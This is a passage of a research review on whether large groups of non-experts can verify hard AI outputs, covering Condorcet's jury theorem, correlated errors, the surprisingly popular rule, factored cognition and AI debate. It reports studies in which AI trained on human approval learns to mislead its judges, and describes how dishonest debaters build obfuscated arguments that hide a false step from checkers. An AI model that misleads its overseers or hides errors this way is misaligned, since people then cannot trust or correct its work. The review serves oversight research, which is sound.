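# Can large coordinated groups of non-experts verify hard AI outputs?

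## The question and what would count as an answer

Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is correct. AI systems have made this harder, because they now write proofs, software and analyses that few people can check alone. An extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) that appeared in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of computer code, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which an AI model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the company broke each law, and someone then has to check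 those answers.

One person may lack the time or training to verify a hard AI output. A large group has more time, and under some conditions it may also make up for missing training. A lay checker is someone who checks a piece of work without the expertise needed to produce it or to judge it as a whole. A crowd is a large group of lay checkers, possibly with a few experts, who combine their work into one verdict.

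The question belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them on the task at hand. Definitions of the problem differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) instead describes it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. A crowd would have to help with both the limited amount of oversight and the possible gap in skill.

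Most methods in the field give the human overseer help from AI. In debate, for example, two AI models argue for different outputs and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets the demanding standard that all such methods stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. A crowd adds more people instead of AI. One reason to do this is that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, a risk that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes as correlated error.

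### Why the outputs are hard to check

AI can produce more output than reviewers can check, even if they understand every line. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. Mathematics already has a backlog of AI-generated proofs that need checking. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) notes that public collections of open problems hold dozens of these proofs. No expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and in several cases the people who submitted them have said that they are not qualified to do so.

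Mathematicians' experience with proof assistants suggests that volume is not the only difficulty in verifying AI outputs, so adding more people may not be enough. A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released as open-source code in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The part of the program that does the checking is deliberately small so that people can audit it. People must still confirm that the formal statement, the version of the theorem written for the machine, matches what the mathematicians meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives an example from the theory of gases, in which a human reader found that a statement Lean had accepted held only trivially, because a class of objects it referred to contained only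 the zero function.

Proof assistants therefore remove most of the material that people would have to check. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files behind ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The machine-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people had to read came to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One disputed statement was 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader. That reader had to be a specialist in von Neumann algebras (a branch of modern analysis) who was also fluent in Lean. The twelve statement files also introduced 218 definitions of their own, which somebody had to compare with the standard meanings. A thousand lay checkers could read the 223 lines repeatedly without getting closer to a verdict, unless someone first turned the comparison into questions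 they could answer.

The remaining difficulty lies in how AI systems learn. Tao observes that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, rather than for the property that this appearance normally indicates. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured the effect for the common method of training a model on human approval. After training, people judging the model's answers to questions made errors 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9%. On programming tasks, the rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were much weaker than current ones, but the mechanism does not depend on their weakness, because a system rewarded for convincing its judges will partly learn how to convince them.

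More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them with an AI advisor. Participants who never learned the right answers came to agree with the advisor 48% of the time if it was always wrong and 38% of the time if it was always right. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, those figures were 21% and 67%. People checking a hard output normally get no such feedback. The study tested individuals on deliberately confusing questions, so its figures do not carry over directly to groups. But they do show why a crowd cannot count on its members' mistakes cancelling out. A well-written error that misleads one reader will probably mislead many others in the same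 direction.

### When checking is easier than producing

The case for crowds rests on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed one only requires scanning each row, column and three-by-three box for the digits 1 to 9, as Bonato explains in *The P vs NP problem*. Twenty-seven people could each do one of these 27 checks without knowing how to solve a sudoku, and if they all honestly and accurately report that their check passed, the solution is valid. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Finding two primes of a thousand digits each from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second.

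These examples are slightly misleading, because people chose them for having answers that are easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also lists tasks where checking is little or no easier than doing the work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that fits in one sentence may need years of trials to test. Preparation can make checking easier, as when someone writes a thorough set of tests for a computer program, but it also takes skill. Osano's *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction for university mathematics, where some checks take a small, bounded amount of effort and others demand nearly as much competence as constructing the work.

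Long prose arguments, forecasts and strategic plans all matter in practice and are hard in this sense. Every sentence in a long argument may be true and the conclusion still not follow, or the flaw may be something the writer left out, which no one reading a single paragraph can see. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. The quality of a strategic plan depends on how other people would respond to it and on alternatives that aren't in the text. Any of these can be divided among many readers, but it is much less clear that their separate findings would combine into a verdict on the whole.

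For many tasks between the sudoku and the strategic plan, errors are easier to confirm than correctness. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts certifying a 50-page proof with checking a single step that someone has alleged is wrong. A reader who can't certify the whole proof may still be able to decide whether that step follows from the one before. The paper calls the evidence for such an allegation a witness, which could be a counterexample, a failing test, or a contradiction between two passages. A witness that holds up shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer that has survived scrutiny because nobody produced a witness may still be incorrect. Similarly, a reader of the company's records can check a "yes, it broke this law" by turning to the page that shows the violation, though it may take a lawyer to say that the law applies. Checking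 a "no" requires going through every page.

### What a verdict must include

A group that checks work can pass a wrong output as correct (a false acceptance) or flag a correct output or step as wrong (a false alarm). Neither rate means much alone, because a group that rejects everything has no false acceptances and a group that accepts everything has no false alarms.

A made-up case shows how overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a crowd examines 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches 40 of the wrong outputs and misses 10. It also flags 95 correct ones, so fewer than a third of its 135 flags are real errors. Its verdicts are right 89.5% of the time, whereas a group that accepted everything unread would be right 95% of the time. The crowd is still more useful, because only about 1.2% of the outputs it accepts are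 wrong, and an expert following up its flags reads 135 outputs instead of 1,000. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) builds on the same reasoning for automated checkers, and aims to screen out as many invalid solutions as possible before they reach an expert while losing very few valid ones.

A verdict on crowd verification should also count the hours it takes. If each output in the example took the crowd twenty hours in total and an expert two, the crowd would have spent 20,000 hours to save the expert 1,730. That may be sensible where experts are very scarce, but not otherwise. Random sampling takes fewer hours. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 90 random audits give a 99% chance of encountering at least one failure when 5% of the work is faulty. But sampling can only reveal that some of the work is faulty, and can't show that any particular unaudited output is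 correct.

Reports that people were "in the loop" often leave all of this out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of code passing through a human gate does not measure how deeply anyone reviewed it, how many defects escaped, or whether the gate changed any decisions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as one more check whose reliability must be established. In a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI raters did better than human raters, and a combination of the two that took the AI's confidence into account did better than either. A crowd should therefore outperform both a single lay person and existing automatic checkers.

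### The gap in the evidence

No study has had a large lay crowd check AI work that surpasses the best human experts and then measured the crowd's errors. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no published work on how human oversight could keep pace with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments AI systems produce when they do AI research. They were concerned with review by trained staff inside AI companies, and there is even less evidence about lay crowds.

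To count false acceptances, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which the tasks are too hard for the lay participants but not for experts, who can grade the results afterwards. If an output is too hard for every expert, nobody can grade it unless its answer is easy to check or the researchers planted the errors themselves, so conclusions about the hardest outputs are extrapolations.

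Several kinds of indirect evidence bear on the question. Theoretical work identifies the conditions under which many weak judgements combine into a strong one, but doesn't establish whether real people meet them. Controlled experiments measure both error rates, usually with small groups, short tasks and answers that somebody already knew. Puzzle-solving contests have drawn thousands of strangers into a single difficult task under real pressure, but a finished puzzle, like a finished sudoku, is usually easy to recognise as correct. Open mathematical collaborations deal with long and difficult arguments, but many of the participants are far from being laypeople. Public fact-checking involves ordinary people, including some who want the system to fail, but the claims are short and people often dispute the correct verdict. The public checking of AI mathematics in 2026 comes closest to the case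 of interest, but proof assistants and specialists did much of the checking, and there is no comparison group to show what lay checkers added.

Four questions run through all of this evidence.

- Can people divide the checking? Decomposition means splitting a large check into smaller ones that different people can do separately, and the hypothesis of factored cognition holds that even hard thinking will survive such splitting. The sudoku divides perfectly. The 223-line statement may not.
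- Do groups correct errors or spread them? Members who talk to each other can point out a mistake that one of them missed, and can also talk each other out of a right answer.
- What does coordination cost? Somebody has to hand out the pieces, keep track of them, merge the results and settle disagreements, and these hours may grow faster than the group does.
- What happens when someone wants the crowd to fail? A participant can damage the work from inside, and one person can pose as hundreds in order to sway a vote. The AI system that produced the output might itself have been trained, in effect, to get past its checkers.

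## Theory of combining many weak judgements

The simplest way to get one verdict from a crowd is to have everyone examine the whole output and take a majority vote on whether it is correct. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when this makes a group more reliable than its members. His mathematics also shows when voting makes the group less reliable, which is a danger if the output was optimised to look right.

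### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet's jury theorem rests on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form. The first is that all voters have the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter was right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 100%.

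To calculate the majority's reliability, take the probability that exactly k voters are right and add it up for every k that makes a majority, from (n + 1)/2 to n:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Eleven such voters reach 75%, and 101 reach 98%. Even a tiny advantage over chance is enough if the group is large. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 58% of the time with 101 voters, but 98% of the time with 10,001.

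The effect reverses when p is below one half. With 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right less than once in a thousand. As the crowd grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, so the majority is almost always right if p is above one half and almost always wrong if p is below it.

### How persuasive errors defeat a majority

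People who do better than chance overall can still do worse than chance on incorrect outputs, which matter most. For example, lay checkers might accept 90% of correct outputs but also 60% of incorrect ones, because the errors are well written. If half of the outputs are incorrect, each checker is right 65% of the time. A majority vote of 101 independent checkers would accept nearly every correct output, but it would also raise the false acceptance rate from 60% to 98%, so the crowd would be right only 51% of the time.

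Training an AI system on human approval can push the accuracy of the people judging it below 50%. Wen and colleagues measured people's error rates in judging answers to questions before and after such training. If those rates applied equally to every question and the judges were independent, a majority vote of 101 judges would be right 92% of the time before the training and 4% of the time after it.

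The imaginary crowd's votes contain enough information to catch the errors, because correct outputs get about 90% approval and wrong ones about 60%. If the organisers required 76 votes out of 101 instead of 51, the crowd would accept nearly all the correct outputs and only about one wrong output in a thousand. But to choose that threshold, the organisers would first have to test the crowd on outputs whose correctness they already knew, and the threshold would keep working as well only if later errors were no more persuasive than the ones in the test. If wrong outputs get as much approval as correct ones, no threshold can separate them.

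### Correlated errors

Votes can be correlated even when they are cast in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never speak to each other may still share evidence, ways of thinking, or a hot and noisy room, any of which can push them towards the same mistake. People checking an AI output are also all influenced by the same text. Experiments on communicating groups have found that discussion can strengthen the correlation.

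The theorem's assumption of independence is more plausible when each output is considered separately, because with the text held fixed, only differences between the checkers remain. But each checker must then be more likely right than wrong on that particular output, which is false for misleading outputs. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such cases. It requires only that each level of accuracy above one half be at least as common across outputs as the level equally far below one half. Larger crowds still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a ceiling equal to the share of outputs on which checkers are more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

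For example, suppose that checkers are right 60% of the time on four outputs out of five, and 40% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. A single checker is right 56% of the time overall and a majority of 101 is right 79% of the time, but no crowd can exceed 80%. The correlation between two checkers' successes is less than 0.03, so even a correlation too weak to notice in a small group can limit the accuracy of a large one.

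A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of independent judges. If every vote has variance σ² and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones. The first hundred are already equivalent to 9.2, and adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 10. A majority of about ten independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right roughly three-quarters of the time, whereas a majority of a thousand such judges is almost certain to be right. This equivalence is only approximate, because crowds with the same average correlation can distribute their errors differently.

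*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the better models more heavily barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

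The same study suggests that people's errors are also correlated, but less so. Ten human votes on each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the formula, this implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16, so an unlimited number of such people would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent judges. The true limit may be lower, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people from the same pool. A mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

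Correlated errors do less harm when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between AI models can be a good sign of correctness if their wrong answers scatter, because the correct answer then gets the most votes. A yes-or-no vote on whether an output is correct has only one wrong answer, so errors can't scatter. Asking people to locate the error may work better. For example, 100 people might look for the one flawed step in a 20-step argument. If only 20 of them find it and the other 80 spread their votes evenly over the remaining 19 steps, the flawed step still gets the most votes, with 20 compared to about four for each of the others.

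Combining judgements can still fail when many voters are drawn to the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), AI models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell from the vote which one.

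Organisers can learn something about whether a crowd's errors are correlated from how often it splits. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest in 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost never wrong. Divided votes are therefore normal even when members are accurate and independent. If a crowd splits much less often than independent voters of the same ability would, and easy questions don't explain it, its members are probably making the same errors.

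### The surprisingly popular rule

One response to a misled majority is to give more weight to people with a good record. This only works if records exist, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even sophisticated weighting schemes struggle to beat a simple majority consistently. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can be used on a single question, without any record. Everyone votes and predicts what percentage of the others will vote each way. The organisers then choose the answer that received a larger share of the vote than the average prediction.

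The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg vote no, and most of them expect to be outvoted. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore very high. The actual vote falls short of it, so the rule selects "no".

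Asking people how confident they are would not achieve the same thing, as Prelec and colleagues prove with an idealised model in which voters reason perfectly from limited evidence. The table compares the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. Votes and confidence are identical in the two cases and only people's predictions of others' votes differ, so no method based on votes and confidence alone could get both right.

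| In the idealised model | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The researchers then tested the rule on 490 items, with groups of between 12 and 51 people. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions. In the test on art prices, both gallery professionals and students without art training were reluctant to call any work expensive. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, and a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The rule corrected for this shared bias by,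 in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. Organisers could have made the same correction with an answer key, but the rule made it using the voters' own predictions.

The rule depends on an informed minority who know the right answer and also realise that most people will get it wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on five AI models that appeared to lack such a minority. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On other sets of questions, the opposite answer did no better than chance, so reversing the rule would not have fixed it. Human crowds have more varied knowledge than these models, but a lay crowd could easily contain nobody who sees the flaw in an advanced proof. Its members' predictions would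 then reflect only how convincing they expect others to find the proof.

Someone who sees the flaw can often point to it, and others can check that one step. The surprisingly popular rule is more useful when people have relevant knowledge that they can't easily demonstrate, such as a dermatologist's impression of a skin lesion. Someone who wants a wrong output to pass can also manipulate the rule by voting for that output and predicting that few others will. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers, but this may not deter someone who cares more about the verdict than the reward.

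### Specialists who can only rule options out

Some questions cross so many fields that nobody can answer them, but a specialist may still be able to rule out one possible answer. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements. The specialists who make them are non-experts on the question as a whole.

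The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options, one of them correct, and a specialist responsible for each option. For each question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that person's option is the answer. A "yes" identifies the correct option, while a "no" rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, each of which was equally likely to be ruled out because the specialist was picked at random.

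Let A be the system's unknown accuracy, and let q be the share of questions on which its answer differs from the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer always differs from it. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), and so differs from it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

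If there are four options and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which can be calculated without anyone knowing the correct answer to any question.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right answer, so an estimate based on exclusions needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many judgements to be as precise as one based on full answers. In the example this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9, so 1,157 exclusions would give the same precision as 300 answers. The multiple rises steeply for a weak system and a long list of options, and is 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Mistakes also affect the estimate more, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. If specialists' mistakes lowered q from 0.90 to 0.88 in the four-option example, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 64%.

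Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, creating the exclusions from the answer keys instead of asking specialists. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for 300 full answers. Combining the full answers with a larger number of exclusions gave 78.0% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. The method did much worse when the model had to sort a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Exclusions gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of over 16 points, while full answers gave 19.4%. The researchers also used their accuracy estimates to guide programs that automatically design AI workflows, and the resulting workflows beat hand-designed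 ones on three benchmarks.

These tests show that the arithmetic works when the exclusions are correct, but they do not measure how often real specialists would exclude the right answer. The method measures a system's average accuracy and does not certify any single output. In the four-option example, an answer that survives one exclusion is 78% likely to be correct, up from 70%. If a second specialist rules out another option, this rises to 87.5%, and the answer is certain only when specialists have ruled out all three alternatives. Even then, the list of alternatives must be complete, and proofs and strategic plans do not come with such a list.

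## Theory of dividing a check into small steps

A proof or a long analysis consists of steps, though it does not come with a list of alternatives to rule out. If each step is simple enough for a lay checker to judge, a crowd can split the steps among its members, and nobody has to understand the whole argument.

### Factored cognition and amplification

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking by dividing it into small steps. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, described a concrete version in a 2018 talk. One person gets a question and about 15 minutes. They can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people who work under the same rules. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to the sub-questions they asked. The questions form a tree, with the original at the top and, at the bottom, questions that somebody can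 answer directly. Questions can link to large objects such as books, so people can ask about a book that none of them has time to read.

A tree of this kind can carry out any computer program, so the format itself doesn't rule out any problem a program can solve. But people with 15 minutes each may not be able to find a good way to divide the problem. Ought expected particular trouble with problems that depend on concepts people learn slowly, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that exercise has built up intuitions by solving many easier ones. A crowd would have to write out what the student has learned, in pieces small enough for strangers to use.

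Trees also grow quickly. If every question splits into two, ten rounds of splitting produce 2,047 questions, or about 512 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Twenty rounds produce about two million questions and 524,000 hours of work. Iterated amplification, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, avoids this work by training an AI model to imitate a person who has helpers. The model then becomes the helper in the next round, and a new model learns to imitate that stronger team. Repeating this should eventually yield one model that does the work of a huge tree, as the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Ought could accept enormous trees because it never planned to have people run them. A crowd without such a model has to do all the work itself, so it can only use trees of modest size, like those Ought later tried in experiments.

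### A worked example

Consider an argument with 200 steps, one of which is false. The question "Is this argument correct?" can be split into 200 smaller questions: "Does this step follow from the earlier steps it relies on?" Three lay checkers examine each step, which takes 600 judgements, or 50 hours at five minutes each. Suppose each checker has a 70% chance of catching the false step and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging any good step, and their mistakes are independent.

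If one flag is enough to mark a step as suspect, the false step goes unmarked only when all three of its checkers miss it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But all three checkers pass a good step only 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the time, so the crowd also marks about 28 of the 199 good steps. If the organisers require two flags, the crowd marks only one or two good steps on average, but the false step goes unmarked with probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or about 22%.

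| Flags needed to mark a step | Chance that the false step escapes | Good steps marked, on average | Chance that a fully correct 200-step argument gets no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 28.4 | Practically zero |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 1.4 | 23% |
| Three of three | 65.7% | 0.02 | 98% |

Marks alone cannot decide whether an argument is correct, because under the two-flag rule more than three-quarters of correct arguments of this length would have at least one marked step (last column). Somebody has to check the marked steps. An expert could do this by reading about 29 of the 200 steps under the one-flag rule. Under the two-flag rule the expert would read only about two, but more than a fifth of false steps would go unmarked.

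A second group of lay checkers could also settle the flags. Suppose nine new people examine each flagged step, and a step counts as false if at least four of them flag it. This takes about 260 more judgements. Without any expert, the crowd now misses the false step about 5% of the time overall and rejects a correct argument only about 2% of the time. However, the 5% figure depends on each checker having a 70% chance of catching the false step. If the step is so well disguised that this chance is only 20%, the same procedure misses it about 96% of the time. A true step that looks wrong to most lay people will also attract flags from both groups. Settling such a step takes someone who knows more, or a further breakdown into smaller steps that lay people can judge.

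### Errors that no single step contains

Some errors would survive even if every checker were perfect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics about different subgroups and then build its analysis around the most surprising one. A checker who repeats any of the calculations will find it correct. The error is in the selection, and only someone who knows how many statistics the agent tried can see it. An argument that treats four cases correctly and forgets a fifth has the same problem. Organisers can add the question "Do these cases cover everything?", but answering it may require the overview that lay checkers lack.

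Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found in *Writeup* that people debating physics problems often defended wrong answers in this way. The debaters broke the problem down badly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework.

The argument may also answer the wrong question. Lean accepted the proof about gases because every step was valid, but the theorem was trivial. 200 people could confirm every step of an argument that a company's contracts comply with last year's law, when the client wanted to know about this year's. Someone who understands what people wanted to know therefore has to read the question at the top of the tree, however simple the questions at the bottom are.

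Words can also change meaning between steps. Barnes and colleagues give the example of someone who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). One checker confirms the first count with 2, 3 and 5. Another takes "between" to include 5 and confirms the second count with 5 and 7. Each reading is reasonable, but together they count 5 twice. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" caused similar trouble, because "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air trapped inside it.

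A crowd could look for shifts in meaning by comparing every pair of steps. But 200 steps form 19,900 pairs, so three checkers per pair would make 59,700 judgements, about a hundred times as many as in the original check. A glossary would reduce the work, but someone would have to write it and decide which differences matter.

### Debate as a way to check one path

In the worked example, the crowd spends nearly all its time on correct steps. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a debate between two AI systems, which could avoid that wasted effort. One system defends the 200-step argument and the other attacks it. The attacker says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and reaches a single step after at most eight choices. People then judge only that step, so all 600 judgements can go to it. If the 600 checkers are independent and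 each is right 70% of the time, their majority is almost never wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a large change to a computer program. The attacker claims that one function gives a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation, the attacker disputes one call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. A person can check which version the program uses without understanding the rest of the code.

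Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect. In its protocol, too, the attacker points to one alleged error and the judge checks only that location.

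Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with shifting terms. The attacker may question a copy of the defender from an earlier point in the debate. That copy cannot know which part of the argument is now under attack. In the example about primes, the attacker would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two counts overlap and the total is wrong; if it doesn't, the second count is wrong. People can't copy themselves, so the researchers suggested that a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer for a human debater.

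*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) replaces the strong assumption of perfect play with debaters of limited computing power. It proves that a fixed number of human judgements can still be enough, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, this would mean showing a person a few sentences instead of the whole document. However, the AI must write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

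### Obfuscated arguments

A debate exposes an error only if the debater attacking the argument knows where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the bad step. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which, and splitting the ranges further does not help.

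Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick another claim B that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. B implies F.
2. If B implies F, then F is true.

Together, the statements "if B, then F" and "B" imply F, which is false. If B is true, the first statement is false. If B is false, the first counts as true in formal logic, and the second is false. The debater then defends each statement the same way, using a new claim each time. A true statement defended this way splits into two true statements, so there is never more than one false statement in a round. After eight rounds there are 256 statements, and nobody knows which one is false.

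Someone who attacks an honest argument can also insist that it must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed, because almost any step they examine is correct. Amplification has a similar weakness. Its tree of questions may include some that the model can't answer, and people may have to unpack the whole tree to find out.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looks deliberately muddled. Barnes and Christiano replied that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to explain to a judge. For example, a physicist may have learned from many earlier problems that a certain approach gets messy, but be unable to justify this step by step. Barnes and Christiano believe experts can be 90% confident of many more answers than they can prove to a lay person in steps.

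Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a search would find an error, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many errors. A crowd can search more than a single judge can. For example, it can check every step of a 200-step argument in 50 hours, but a million steps at the same rate would take 250,000 hours. Its members must also be accurate. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Checkers who wrongly flag 5% of good steps can't reliably make such fine distinctions.

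### Prover-estimator debate and stability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent does not have to find the error. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits it further in the next round. People judge only the final subclaim. The prover earns points in proportion to how wrong or inconsistent the estimates are, but only if it got the direction of the error right.

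Suppose both sides can tell that the 200-step argument is wrong, but neither can find the error. The estimator can assume that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true, but the whole argument no chance of being right. The prover can't exploit these estimates, because almost any step it picks will be true, and the estimate for that step will be off by only half a percentage point.

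Unfortunately, the estimator can say the same about an honest argument whose 200 steps are all true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but still only half a point off on each step, so the honest prover earns almost nothing. To exclude such arguments, the researchers require stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

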